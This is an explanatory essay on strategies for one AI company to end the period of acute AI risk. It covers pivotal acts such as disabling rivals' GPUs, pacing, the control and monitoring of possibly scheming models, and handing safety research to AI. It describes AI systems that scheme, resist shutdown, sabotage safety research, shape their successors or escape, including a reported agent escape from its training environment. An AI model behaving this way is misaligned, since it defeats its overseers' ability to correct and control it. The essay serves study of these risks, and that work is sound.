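# Plans in which a leading AI company ends the period of acute AI risk

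## What it would mean for one company to end the danger

Some plans for surviving the arrival of very powerful artificial intelligence depend on a private company. One developer gets ahead of the others and then uses its position to stop them, to buy time for safety research, or to set rules that the rest follow. These plans aim to prevent anyone from building an AI system that escapes control or helps someone commit mass murder, and does irreversible damage. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that the AI safety theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded, wrote in 2017 about what a single project would need to carry out such a plan. By late 2026 the head of one of the largest AI companies was discussing a version of it with his staff.

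### Altman's three endgames

In the week of 13 October 2026, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman told employees about three proposals for reaching superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) without disaster. The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* first reported this on 19 October, and other outlets relayed the details.

One proposal is an international inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations body that checks on countries' use of nuclear material. Altman leaned towards this one, and had argued for it publicly in May 2023 with two OpenAI colleagues, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. *Altman proposes three "endgame paths" for AI development* (Long Yue, 2026) recounts that they wanted a body that could inspect systems, require audits and track the use of computing power and energy. In June 2026 OpenAI again called for an international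 organisation, one that could slow the development of the most advanced systems when safety work falls behind. Such a body needs every country that builds leading models to take part, including China.

Altman called another proposal the "Demis plan", after Demis Hassabis of the laboratory DeepMind, who suggested it about ten years ago. Its model is CERN, the particle physics centre that dozens of countries run together. The main AI companies would merge or put their work through one organisation, which would supply new models to the member countries. According to Infobae, an Argentine news site, the reasoning is that with no competing laboratories, nobody has a motive to release a stronger system before checking it.

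He called the remaining proposal the "Eliezer plan", after Yudkowsky. Under this plan, one developer is the first to reach recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces their more capable successors. The developer becomes so rich and powerful that it can take computing power away from everyone else and, in Altman's phrase, "melt everyone else's GPUs". GPUs are the chips that train and run AI models. The Brazilian newspaper Correio do Estado takes the phrase to mean that one company controls or neutralises its competitors' access to chips, whether or not it physically destroys any.

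Altman said of the single-firm outcome, "Obviously I think that one's terrible," according to The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals*. He said he mentioned it only for completeness. Some employees took this as a dig at Anthropic, OpenAI's main competitor, because Yudkowsky has old ties to people at the core of Anthropic. Altman also told staff that OpenAI could not let itself fall behind its competitors, and according to Inc. Russia, he complained that hardly any of the proposals for limiting the speed of development were viable. The inspectorate and the merged laboratory both need large-scale coordination among companies or governments, and a company that cannot let itself fall behind will find it hard to go first. OpenAI plans to decide within a year which path to promote.

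Altman had made his objection more fully in July, on a podcast of the start-up investor Y Combinator. He said it would be terrible for one company, person or model to hold more power than the rest of the world combined, and called that a long-term disaster even if it brought some safety benefit in the short term. People who defend plans built on a leading company start from that short-term benefit, and most of them deny that the disaster has to follow.

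### A lead is not yet an advantage

The *acute risk period* is the time during which some developer could build an AI system that causes an irreversible catastrophe and nothing reliably prevents it. The period can be under way even if every existing system is harmless, because it depends on whether somebody could build a dangerous one. Good behaviour by the most careful company doesn't end it, because another company may be careless. The *exit* is the change that permanently ends the acute risk period.

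Neither term assumes that the actor is a company. MIRI's 2024 strategy update described a "megaproject" that humanity as a whole might take on to end the period. In 2017, MIRI thought more in terms of a single AI project, which should build systems with only as much capability as the job requires. Some readers took this as permission to do the minimum of safety work too. *Two clarifications about "Strategic Background"* corrected them, explaining that developers should put alignment (making an AI system reliably do what its developers intend) first and also keep capabilities minimal, because each added capability is another thing to align and another that can fail.

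The *leading company* is the private developer with the most advanced AI system, released or not. In late 2026 the candidates are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. *AI #195*, a November issue of Zvi Mowshowitz's weekly survey of the field, lists their newest models as Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, and Hydrogen and Neon. Astra equals Fable on one combined index of test results and trails it by three points on another.

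A company's *lead* is the time its nearest rival would need, at the rival's current pace, to match the leading company's best system. A *decisive strategic advantage* is superiority great enough to let its holder dominate every rival, including states. A lead can fall far short of that. Suppose Company A's best system can finish software jobs that take a skilled person 32 hours. Company B's best system can finish 16-hour jobs, and the length of job it can finish doubles every four months, so A's lead is four months. That lead helps A sell a better product and attract better staff, but it doesn't let A force B to stop. B still has its own chips and engineers, and the country that hosts both companies still has its courts, police and army.

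If A's system then takes over A's research, and A's figure doubles every month while B goes on as before, four months later A is at 512 hours and B is at 32. B needs four more doublings to reach 512 hours, which takes sixteen months at its pace. This is why so many of the plans rest on recursive self-improvement, which could turn a small lead into a large one. For a decisive advantage, A would still have to use those sixteen months to acquire some means of overruling B and every government that objected.

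The nearest historical case, the US monopoly on nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, is larger than anything in that example. Convergence Analysis, a research group that works on AI governance, credits the United States in an essay on strategy with at least the threat of a decisive strategic advantage during those years. The Soviet Union still tested its own bomb in 1949. Albert Einstein, considering a preventive war during the monopoly, noted that no military leader thought the Soviet Union would surrender without a difficult ground invasion of Europe and Asia. So the United States had no easy way to use its bombs to keep others from building their own. The sides disagree a great deal about whether it would be easier to use a superhuman AI system to control rivals.

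### Three uses for a lead

A company can try to disable its rivals by reaching some capability first and using it to deprive them of chips or make their dangerous projects fail in some other way. Yudkowsky calls the extreme case a *pivotal act*, a single action, usually done with powerful AI, that ends the acute risk period by itself. This approach is attractive because nobody else has to agree to it. But without that agreement, rivals and governments can be expected to resist, so it demands the most power. The company must also have solved alignment well enough to trust its system with the task.

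Alternatively, the company can use its lead to work on safety. If it is twelve months ahead, it can hold back its strongest system for six months, study it, fix the problems it finds, and still be ahead. Deliberately slowing the growth of capabilities so that safety work can keep up is called *pacing*. A company can do this alone, but it gives up some of its lead. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, after an AI agent escaped the closed environment it was training in, and that it did so "at a real competitive cost". Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that Altman and Brockman proposed a remedy on 30 November. Laboratories would share limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people, and each would have to prove that its safeguards were adequate before passing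 the next threshold. The limits would loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew.

Time alone does not end the danger, though, because when the six months are over the rivals are six months closer. The safety work has to produce something that changes the situation, such as methods the rivals adopt, or a trustworthy system that can help stop them or defend against them.

A leading company can shape the rules and defences that everyone lives under. It can show regulators which safeguards are practical, and use its models to find and repair weaknesses before other developers' models exploit them. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are setting up a Standards Authority for Frontier AI, due at the end of 2026 or early in 2027, which would support independent evaluators inside each company. Anthropic has also sent members of Congress a draft bill that would let the Commerce Department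 halt a laboratory's training runs, or the use of its models, where the AI could cause more than a billion dollars in losses or kill or seriously injure more than fifty people. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang have opposed this sort of regulation, arguing that it protects incumbents.

Setting rules requires less force than disabling rivals, and it does not require a winner. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, the essay behind the November proposal, says competition between companies helps prevent "a concentration of power". Mint's *'People must remain in control of future'* quotes another line from the essay, which favors a market with room for many successful firms over a race with a single victor. But setting rules does require the other companies to comply, including those that dislike the rules and those in countries where the rules have no force.

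### Keeping the danger ended

Military planners use the phrase *theory of victory* for an account of what winning would look like and how to get there. Convergence Analysis applies the phrase to AI and says the endgame should be *existential security*, a state in which the risk of AI destroying humanity's future is negligible, either indefinitely or for long enough that people can plan carefully what they want from the technology.

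The remaining risk has to be negligible because even a low risk adds up when it recurs. If the chance of catastrophe is the same number *p* every year, the chance of getting through *T* years is (1 − *p*)^*T*, and the average wait for the catastrophe is 1/*p* years. At one per cent a year, humanity's chance of getting through a century is about 37 per cent. Convergence Analysis wants an expected time to failure of several hundred or several thousand years. An expected time of 500 years means that *p* is 0.2 per cent, which still leaves a roughly 18 per cent chance of catastrophe within a century. By this standard, the world has not yet exited the period of acute risk from nuclear weapons, because mutually assured destruction, in which each side holds back for fear of retaliation, works only as long as the leaders of nuclear states act rationally.

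The endgame must also keep humanity's options open. A world that is safe for a thousand years under an arrangement that people hate and cannot change fails this test. The strategy has to be plausible, and Convergence Analysis gives the hope that every company will voluntarily stop at once as an implausible example. It also has to include actions somebody can take, which rules out "getting lucky" with some unforeseen technical barrier. The whole theory should hold up whether progress is fast or slow and whether alignment is easy or hard, which in practice probably means a set of conditional plans.

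Bertrand Russell's theory of victory for the atomic bomb had both a strategy and an endgame. Shortly after Hiroshima and Nagasaki, he proposed that the United States use its temporary superiority to insist on disarmament everywhere else, by brief wars if necessary. The endgame was an international authority with sole power to make the bombs, control over all uranium, and armed forces to guard it. Einstein rejected preventive war, partly because he thought even a victorious America would spend generations rebuilding Western Europe and policing the Soviet Union.

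A leading company that had stopped its rivals would also have to keep watch, or hand the task to someone who could. The people it stopped would still have their knowledge, and chips and methods would go on improving, so a project that needs a huge data centre this year might need a much smaller one later. Convergence Analysis describes one possible arrangement, an "AI Leviathan", as a single well-controlled AI system, or an agency equipped with AI, that has the power to enforce existential security. It might come about because a first mover imposes a halt on everyone else, or because several parties agree to create it. The risk, according to Convergence Analysis, is that mistakes in the design become permanent. The other two endgames in its essay are an internationally agreed moratorium and *defensive acceleration*, in which the defensive uses of AI stay ahead of the offensive ones. A company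 might use its lead to help bring about either of these, but it could not complete them alone.

### Seven questions

*Two clarifications* repeats MIRI's list of what an adequate project needs: strong operational security, closed research, trustworthy command, a commitment to the common good, a security mindset, sufficient resources, and heavy priority for alignment. *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects* explains sufficient resources as whatever a project needs to stay a year or more ahead of less cautious projects. The list omits shareholders, courts and foreign governments. With those added, anyone who proposes that a company end the acute risk period has seven questions to answer.

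1. How long does a lead last? Whatever the company means to do with its lead, it has to finish before the nearest rival arrives.
2. Can the company protect its lead? Anyone who copies the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, has the model.
3. Who inside the company decides? MIRI wanted a command structure that understood the danger from top to bottom, and non-technical leaders who would not object if the technical ones had to delete the code or abort the project.
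4. Would a company under commercial pressure slow down? Anthropic went public in November 2026, and OpenAI has been preparing to sell shares as well.
5. What does the law permit? Competitors can sue a company that cuts them off from chips, and prosecutors can charge one that sabotages other people's computers.
6. How would governments respond? In June 2026 the United States placed export restrictions on Anthropic over possible vulnerabilities in its Fable model, and the company closed access to the model for a time.
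7. Could a private company have the right to act? The people who would live with the result did not choose the company, and most of them would learn of the decision afterwards.

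## Stopping every other project with a pivotal act

Altman's "Eliezer plan" comes from an argument that Yudkowsky has made for years. *AGI Ruin* (Yudkowsky, 2022) is a long list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do the whole range of thinking that people can. Yudkowsky argued that the first project to build a powerful enough AI must use it to prevent everyone else from building one. He also argued that nobody knows how to build an AI that could do this safely, or is on course to find out in time, which makes his argument hard to use as a plan. MIRI has since backed an international halt.

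### Why being careful isn't enough

Yudkowsky starts from the claim that a sufficiently capable AI will kill everybody if its makers get its goals wrong. They can learn from mistakes with weaker systems but not from one that leaves nobody alive, so they have to get it right on what he calls the "first critical try". They also face a deadline. Because GPUs are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better algorithms, he supposes that two years after the leading developer can destroy the world, five others can too. After that, weaker and weaker groups can do it with a smaller and smaller share of the world's computing power. If all the large developers agreed to hold back, they would only postpone the deadline, unless progress in chips and software stopped everywhere on Earth.

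Suppose a careful company has a 2 per cent chance of making a fatal mistake, and each of five other companies has a 20 per cent chance. If the chances are independent, humanity survives all six with probability 0.98 × 0.8^5, or about 32 per cent. Making the careful company's own work perfect would raise that to 33 per cent, while stopping the other five would raise it to 98 per cent. This is why Yudkowsky says he would accept an AI that carried out a pivotal act with a less than 50 per cent chance of killing more than a billion people. The calculation leaves out anything that might make the other five more careful, and most objections to his conclusion start there.

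Yudkowsky holds that there is no "pivotal weak act", meaning one that would stop the other projects using an AI weak enough to be safe. The other developers don't want to be stopped, and they are about as capable as the company trying to stop them. If people could devise and carry out a plan that overcame that opposition, they could start today without waiting for AI. So the plan has to depend on an AI working out something that people could not, and an AI that can do that in the real world is dangerous for the same reason that it is useful. He says a weaker system, such as a chatbot that makes scientifically literate arguments on Twitter, might be nice but wouldn't prevent Facebook's AI laboratory from destroying the world six months later.

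Yudkowsky's argument that no weak AI could stop every other project is good if politics is held fixed. But one commenter in the 2022 debate pointed out that technical and political ability can substitute for each other: a person who already ruled the world would not need a superintelligence, and someone who could build a perfectly obedient one in a basement could do without allies. A fairly weak AI that helped governments inspect data centres might be enough if the governments wanted to do it. Yudkowsky's claim therefore rests partly on his expectation that they won't want to.

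Yudkowsky's usual example of a strong enough act is "burn all GPUs." He says he doesn't advocate it. He thinks hunting down every chip with microscopic machines would be needlessly hard to do safely, and he considers it a mild overestimate of the power the real task would need. The acts he takes seriously are outside the Overton window, the range of ideas people can respectably discuss, so he picked one he could honestly disown. He also uses the example to test proposed alignment methods, asking how they would be used on a system able to shut down all the world's GPUs. Often they only work on systems too weak to do that.

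### What the term covers

Yudkowsky and those on his side of this debate define a pivotal act more strictly than many of the people who argue about it. The entry *Pivotal act* on Arbital, a reference site where Yudkowsky wrote much of the AI material, defines it as an action that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. Until late 2021, "pivotal" could also describe catastrophes. Researchers then restricted it to good events that secure a win or make one far more likely.

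Arbital illustrates the threshold for a pivotal act with a deck of cards. Each new AI system is a card drawn from the deck, and the game ends with a red ace (a superintelligence that goes well) or a black one (a superintelligence that doesn't). Raising the share of red aces from 10 to 90 per cent is pivotal, while raising it from 50 to 51 per cent is highly desirable but not pivotal. Curing cancer and making a billion dollars on the stock market don't qualify. An oracle that proves mathematical theorems doesn't either, because nobody knows which theorem would save the world.

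Some pivotal acts don't involve attacking anyone. One is making people so much more intelligent that the best of them clearly surpass the smartest people alive now. Another is copying fifty researchers' brains into software and running them at 10,000 times normal speed, so that each does about 27 years of thinking per day. This wouldn't end the danger by itself, since the researchers might still fail to solve alignment, but they would no longer be working under the same deadline as everyone else.

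People often use "pivotal act" more loosely than its definition allows. Raemon writes in *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that most people picked the phrase up from context and never read the definition. Some use it for anything that helps, which Arbital specifically warns against because almost any research helps something that helps AI safety. Others use it for any delay of a few years, which would be pivotal only if somebody had a plan for using those years to make the world safe. In *Pivotal Acts might Not be What You Think they are*, Mayer (2023) objected to a third reading, that the phrase means deploying AGI to take over the world.

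These uses make people argue past each other, because an objection to sabotaging rivals doesn't apply to the fifty researchers, and the example of the fifty researchers doesn't show that a company should sabotage anyone. Even a treaty might count under the strict definition if it worked well enough. Arbital gives a unified world government that closely monitors dangerous technologies as a borderline case. One weakness of the strict definition is that nobody can know beforehand what will matter in a billion years. A leading company faces a narrower question, which is whether it should be ready to use its AI to stop everyone else without their agreement.

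### An AI that does one enormous thing

In a 2021 discussion with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, Yudkowsky gave a fuller version of his example, which Issa Rice's wiki entry *Pivotal act* quotes: "Build self-replicating open-air nanosystems and use them (only) to melt all GPUs." The hard part is "only", because an AI capable of building the nanosystems must also be aligned enough to do nothing else with that capability.

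An AI system can't learn to perform a pivotal act by practising it. Developers usually train systems through huge numbers of attempts, but nobody can run a million failed attempts at building nanotechnology, and a company can't try a thousand times to burn the world's GPUs because people would notice. The system therefore has to learn on safe, easily repeated problems and then succeed at something far outside them. Its good behaviour has to carry over just as far, and *AGI Ruin* argues on several grounds that ability carries over more easily. Training can correct a wrong belief about the world because it causes failures, but a system with a wrong goal can behave perfectly in every test and go wrong only in the new situation. The ability also won't stay narrow, which Yudkowsky illustrates by saying that nobody can build a system that drives red cars but can't drive blue ones.

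The company's staff can't make up for this by checking the AI's plan before approving it. If they could trace all of the plan's effects on the world, they could nearly write it themselves and wouldn't need the AI. An AI capable enough to be worth asking could also get a harmful plan past them.

Yudkowsky sees two ways to make such an AI safe, and thinks neither is available. Its makers could give it exactly the goals that humanity would want on reflection, and then let it act without supervision. He thinks those goals are far too complicated to teach correctly on a first try. Alternatively, they could make it *corrigible*, meaning willing to let people correct it or switch it off even though its goals aren't quite right. But almost any goal gives an AI a reason to avoid being switched off, since it can't pursue the goal afterwards. MIRI looked for a formula for an agent that would accept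 shutdown without seeking it, and failed. Yudkowsky compares the task to training a system on arithmetic and then getting it to believe, as a special case, that 222 + 222 = 555.

Many researchers think Yudkowsky is too pessimistic about this, but a company that means to act needs to know that its own AI is an exception before its nearest rival catches up. A reasonable chance that he is wrong is not enough. The OpenAI agent that escaped its training environment in September was much weaker than any AI in Yudkowsky's argument.

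### Critch's case against intending it

Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, argued against the idea in two essays in 2022, the second partly a reply to Yudkowsky. He accepted that AGI could cause human extinction, and that if the first group to build it safely lets everyone else continue, somebody will probably build an unsafe one. But he denied that the first group should therefore build weapons against other people's hardware. He had met at least a dozen people who seriously believed that it should.

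Much of his case concerns the years before the act, when the company only intends it. The company has to hire people who will tolerate an adversarial stance towards the rest of the world, and those people will be poor at cooperating with outsiders. As it grows, new staff will doubt the plan, and their colleagues will begin to distrust them. Rivals will hear about the plan from people who change jobs. Fearing for their property and perhaps their physical safety, they'll race harder and take more risks to build powerful AI first. A chief executive who recruits engineers willing to break into other companies' systems also has to worry that one of them will leave with a thumb drive and act on their own idea of the greater good. If the company does get its powerful AI, years of preparation will push it to act quickly, before anyone can stop it.

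Critch agreed that humanity should have ways to shut down a runaway AI, such as devices that disable electronics with an electromagnetic pulse, but he didn't want AI companies to plan them. In his alternative, a company would come across alarming capabilities well before AGI and could demonstrate them to influential outsiders who had doubted the danger. Those people could then help bring in regulation.

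In the second essay he called the goal a *pivotal outcome* and the route to it a *pivotal process*, which many institutions carry out in pieces. His example was an "AI immune system", in which the internet becomes far more secure and a network of pulse devices shuts down any infrastructure that seems to be running rogue AI. It would be a pivotal act if one company imposed this system, but if several states and companies each built part of it, the change could come gradually and nobody would have to fear that a single laboratory was about to remake the world. He agreed with Yudkowsky that no weak act would be enough, but drew the opposite conclusion, that one actor shouldn't try because it could succeed only by doing something so dangerous.

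### What survives the replies

Yudkowsky answered that Critch's proposal was scary too, and that Critch had left the scary parts vague. He asked who would run the pulse devices, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what they would do to a country that refused. He said he had used "burn all GPUs" to be frank about the scary parts. Since Critch wanted to persuade governments, Yudkowsky invited him to start by getting them to ban gain-of-function research (experiments that make viruses more dangerous), a task that ought to be vastly simpler.

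He is right that the end state needs coercion whoever builds it. Ten countries that shared the work of building the devices would still have to coerce an eleventh that refused to go along. But Critch's point about how to get there still holds. When many institutions build a system in stages, they have a chance to notice and reverse mistakes at each stage, and they don't have to trust one company's AI with the whole job. The coercion would also start with much of the world's force behind it instead of against it.

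Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, replied at more length. He thought that somebody would destroy the world within a few years of the first AGI unless a decisive change came first. Careful projects would already be slower than careless ones, and extra partners and procedures could slow them further. He also argued that a policy can be "safe" in that it does no direct harm and still lead to harm. His example was the US Food and Drug Administration, which blocked Covid-19 tests early in the pandemic, protecting people from faulty tests while the disease spread. Critch had listed the harms of planning a pivotal act, and Bensinger was right that such a list isn't enough to tell whether the alternative is better.

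Bensinger also worried about stigma around discussing pivotal acts. He argued that even if there is only a one in ten chance that humanity will need one, people should be able to discuss the options openly and long in advance, so that nobody has to improvise at the last minute. This argument supports public research on pivotal acts, but not secret preparation by a company. It is possible to agree with both Bensinger and Critch, because the distrust Critch described comes mostly from a company's intentions.

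The alignment researcher John Wentworth made a comparison that Critch hadn't. He thought that aiming for a unilateral act was several orders of magnitude more likely to succeed than trying to get the major governments to act together, even after allowing for everyone's hostile reactions. Critch replied that Wentworth was still judging the act separately from the years spent intending it. Neither supported his position with a calculation. Bensinger estimated that if the world is saved, there is about a 2 to 5 per cent chance that a pivotal process will be what saves it. A commenter on the other side of the debate gave planned pivotal acts roughly the same chance.

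Another commenter argued that the company's attitude hardly matters, because a well-aligned AI would talk it out of a foolish act or into a wise one. That may be true when the company decides whether to act, but it doesn't help with rivals who by then have spent years reacting to what they think the company intends.

The disagreement is mainly about whether governments will respond to evidence, and the record on that has changed since 2022. Yudkowsky's case is hard to reconcile with the US export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable model. But those restrictions were one government's temporary action against one of its own companies, far short of the shared global enforcement that Critch's immune system would need.

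### How much time it would buy

If a company burned every GPU in the world, governments would immediately regard it as an enemy, and they could rebuild the chip factories. Several people raised this in the 2022 discussion, and one reply was that melting the GPUs wouldn't count as a pivotal act unless something also stopped people from making new ones. That reply defends the definition but makes the task much bigger. The company would have to keep the factories shut for as long as the danger lasts, even against armies trying to reopen them, which comes close to governing the world. Defenders suggested subtler methods, such as AI-driven persuasion, or tiny machines that destroy GPUs and are very hard to eradicate. A sceptic replied that people would design chips the machines didn't recognise.

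The act itself would also take time. A critic with engineering experience compared it with Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's uranium centrifuges. Stuxnet's makers knew which equipment they were attacking, and by the usual estimate they destroyed about a tenth of it. A pivotal act would have to reach nearly all of its targets, including machines with no connection to the internet. If it relied on nanotechnology, somebody would first have to build a factory. The critic put the wait for ordinary electronic parts at 12 to 15 weeks in normal times, so a company with a four-month lead could spend most of it waiting for one delivery. Yudkowsky's answer, in effect, is that a superintelligence wouldn't need the factory. He imagines it emailing DNA sequences to firms that make proteins to order, and persuading someone to mix the results. Neither account has been tested, so a company can't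 base its schedule on the faster one.

Copying researchers into software looks better on this measure, because it speeds up alignment research instead of delaying other projects. If alignment needs thirty years of unbroken thought, a ten-year halt is twenty years too short, while researchers running at 10,000 times normal speed would need about 26 hours. Experiments that depend on the outside world would still take their usual time. A company able to run human minds on computers would also probably have already built dangerous AI beyond human level, because a copied mind is only a lower limit on what those computers can do.

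Even an act that shuts down every competing project for good may not leave much time. In one thought experiment, the UN Security Council authorises an AI that does this perfectly. Pressure inside the arrangement still forces people to launch a superintelligence soon afterwards, and a global electorate has to choose the superintelligence's goal in a hurry. Nearly all of the candidate goals are fine, but one has a flaw that nobody has spotted. Under it, people live very long and happy lives, but humanity dies out over a few dozen generations without anyone minding. With more time, somebody might have found the flaw.

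Pressure on the group that carried out the pivotal act could come from allies who fall out, operators who grow old or lose power, or doubts about whether the controlling AI will stay obedient for decades. The act therefore stops other projects only for as long as it holds rivals back and the group stays together. A private company might not stay together for long, because it would have to keep its staff, shareholders and AI in line while prosecutors prepared criminal charges.

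## Spending a lead on safety before going further

A pivotal act needs an AI that the company can already trust with enormous power. A company that is ahead but can't trust its AI that far might use its lead to make the AI trustworthy enough. It would stop increasing its systems' capability at some chosen level, set them to work on alignment, and go further only when the results were good enough or its rivals were about to catch up. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, has worked this idea out in the most detail. Redwood studies how to get useful work from AI systems that may be working against their makers. Greenblatt considers a company's lead a poor substitute for the time the work needs.

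### Four plans and the time each allows

*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) sorts plans by political will, meaning how much people with power are willing to give up to keep AI systems from seizing control. More political will allows more time for safety work.

| Plan | Who is willing to slow down | Time for safety work |
|---|---|---|
| A | The major powers, under a strong international agreement | About ten years |
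| B | The US government, which secures a lead for the purpose | One to three years |
| C | The leading company, on its own | Its lead of two to nine months |
| D | A small team inside an unwilling company | Whatever the team can get |

He adds a Plan E, in which hardly anyone is trying to reduce the risk and the most useful work is persuading more people to try. He puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7 per cent under Plan A, about 45 per cent under Plan D and 75 per cent under Plan E. These are one researcher's guesses, and the ranking is more reliable than the exact figures. He advises people to work mainly on Plans C and D, based on both how likely and how dangerous each situation is.

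For Plan D, *Ten people on the inside* imagines about ten staff who care about the danger at a company that mostly doesn't. They can't stop a training run, and they get little computing power. The essay argues that they could still cut the risk substantially, especially if the many worried people outside the company prepare research that such a team could use with few resources.

*AI 2040*, a July 2026 scenario from the AI Futures Project, describes Plan A, in which the United States and China jointly delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The project offers this as a recommendation, not a prediction. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who co-wrote the scenario, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that delay "gives society more time to prepare". Rodriguez and Cox, introducing an interview with him, describe the delay as a cautious decade for solving alignment and spreading the technology's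 power widely. Under Plan C, a company has only its lead of a few months for the safety work.

### Where Plan C would pause

Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen, another *AI 2040* author, drew up an alignment roadmap to go with the scenario, which they describe as rough notes. Much of it concerns Plan C. They assume the leading company is one to twelve months ahead, a wider range than Greenblatt used earlier. Its leaders will make large sacrifices, such as slowing down for several months, but will also be inclined to press ahead and accept a large risk in order to win. Greenblatt and Larsen expect real companies to behave less sensibly.

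The company spends the first phase preparing, until roughly the point when AI triples the speed at which its researchers can improve AI. From then on, the systems can do a lot of safety research, but they are also capable enough to raise a serious worry about *scheming*, in which an AI hides its real aims and works against its makers while appearing to cooperate. The company keeps scaling up anyway, relying on safeguards, called *control*, that are intended to hold even if the AI is trying to get round them. People and weaker, more trusted AI systems watch what the strong ones do and limit what they can access.

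The pause starts when the systems become capable enough for a *handoff*, in which the company lets AI take over safety research and decisions that people can no longer check closely. A system at this level must be able to do both AI research and safety research by itself, perhaps after some extra training in narrow skills. It doesn't have to be trustworthy yet, because the purpose of the pause is to make it trustworthy.

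Continuing to the handoff level before stopping helps because better AI gets more safety research done in a month, and the systems under study more closely resemble the dangerous ones. This advantage runs out beyond that level. A smarter AI could produce results faster, but progress would be limited by how quickly people could check them. It would also be more dangerous if it turned out to be scheming.

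The stopping point can vary with a company's situation. A company with an unusually large lead could pause earlier and still have time for a second pause at the handoff level, and one whose safeguards are about to fail might have to pause earlier. A company could go further before pausing if it had found a reliable way to prevent scheming in somewhat smarter systems, or if it wanted a different way out, such as copying human minds into software. Greenblatt and Larsen very tentatively guess that copying minds would take three to five years even with powerful AI and enormous funding, which makes it almost hopeless on a company's schedule.

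They rank what a misaligned AI might do before the handoff. The most serious is secretly shaping the next model to share the AI's goals, since that model will help build the one after it. Sabotaging the safety research is second, and winning political influence inside the company is third. Escaping is last, because an escaped AI would lose access to the huge data centres where the company is training the next generation.

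### What the safety work consists of

Much of the work is repeated testing. In a *control evaluation*, staff test whether an AI that was trying its best to cause harm could get past the safeguards. This requires measuring the AI's abilities, which is easier than measuring its goals.

Researchers study scheming by building systems that resemble a schemer in some way and testing fixes on them. They might train a model to behave deceptively, or set up unusual conditions in which it does so without being trained to. However, a fix that works on an artificial schemer may not work on a real one.

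Other tests try to predict how the AI would behave after the handoff, when nobody will be checking its work. Researchers could give a system only what people knew in 2005 and see whether its ideas about strategy make sense in hindsight, or ask it to rediscover safety results that nobody has published. The company then trains the AI to do better, holding back some tests to see whether the improvement carries over to them. This approach assumes that the AI isn't scheming, because a capable schemer would pass the tests anyway.

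If the company catches its AI scheming, Greenblatt and Larsen want it to tell the public, keep records that outsiders can verify, and use the case to push for Plan A. They also prepare for the possibility that this persuades nobody. The company might then repeatedly catch its systems misbehaving and keep using them because it thinks its rivals would do worse.

### Dividing a five-month lead

Suppose a company has a five-month lead. The numbers here are illustrative, except for one assumption from the roadmap's estimates: if AI multiplies the speed of capability research by some factor, it multiplies the speed of safety research by that factor to the power of 0.6. Safety research gains less because its results are harder to check.

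The company's AI already speeds up capability research by a factor of 15. Another month of training would raise that to 40, the handoff level in this example. The company saves the fifth month for the AI systems to use after the handoff and divides its computing power over the other four months as follows.

| | Further capability | Testing | Safety research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month 1, training up to the handoff level | 70% | 10% | 20% |
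| Months 2 to 4, the pause | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| Total, in months of the company's full computing power | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The 10 per cent for capability during the pause goes to training in narrow skills, such as judging a safety argument. At the handoff level the AI speeds up safety research by a factor of 40^0.6, or about 9, so the three-month pause yields about 27 months of ordinary research labour.

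If the company had stopped at once, it would have had four months at about 5 times normal speed (15^0.6), or 20 months' worth of work, and its AI would still be too weak to take over. If it had first trained for three months and reached a multiplier of 100, it would have had one month at about 16 times normal speed (100^0.6), or 16 months' worth of work, with a more dangerous AI. The calculation covers only labour. Experiments also need computing power, which AI researchers can't supply by working faster.

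How much research the pause yields depends heavily on the speed-up at the handoff level, which nobody knows. Larsen's 80 per cent interval for it runs from 5 to 100 times, so the same three months could yield anywhere from 8 to 48 months of research. The company may also be wrong about its lead. If the nearest rival is three months behind instead of five, the company loses the month it was saving and a third of the pause.

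Greenblatt tentatively estimated in Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (February 2026) that, if the initial handoff to AI systems went well, they would have a better than 90 per cent chance of managing the remaining risks with about one month of lead. He didn't derive the figure from a model, and most of the difficulty is in making the initial handoff go well.

One writer's calculation, meant to explain Greenblatt's reasoning, suggests why he would hand over to AI systems at all. Suppose a rival is three months from runaway self-improvement, and dealing with that safely needs between 25 and 125 years of intellectual progress. The work would have to go 100 to 500 times faster than normal. People who check everything might manage a tenfold speedup, even with clever methods for supervising AI. Only AI systems that don't wait for approval could go fast enough. The case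 for an early handoff would be much weaker if the safe route needed only two or three years of work, and nobody has a good estimate of how much it needs.

### Magma, a checklist and a playbook

Josh Clymer, another AI safety researcher, wrote a plan in early 2025 for an imagined company called Magma. Magma is responsible but has strong competitors, and it can't count on them or on governments to slow anyone down. It wants to lower the risk from all AI, including its own, so besides making its own systems safe, it tries to keep dangerous models from spreading, give away its safety methods, inform governments and the public, and build defences against other people's AI.

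Magma's first priority is to scale aggressively until AI meaningfully speeds up its own software research. Until then, it spends most of its safety budget on preparation: warning people about the risks, getting ready to extract safety research from AI, and building extreme security. Clymer reasons that AI will later be able to do far more safety research than Magma's staff can now, so Magma should be ready to use it.

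Until its AI starts to speed up research, Magma goes as fast as it can, so from outside it looks much like a reckless company. A company that never intended to slow down could follow the first half of the plan and claim to be following all of it.

Clymer's plan can end in a handoff once AI has made Magma's human safety researchers obsolete, in a long pause that the leading developers coordinate, or in Magma deliberately giving up its lead. Greenblatt and Larsen also include this last option, which they call "self immolation". The company stops scaling, lets others overtake it, and puts everything into safety research that it can pass on to whoever carries out a handoff. Giving up the lead would also be a large enough sacrifice to show governments that the company meant its warnings. Greenblatt and Larsen think it might look like the obviously right choice in hindsight, though they expect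 chief executives to resist it.

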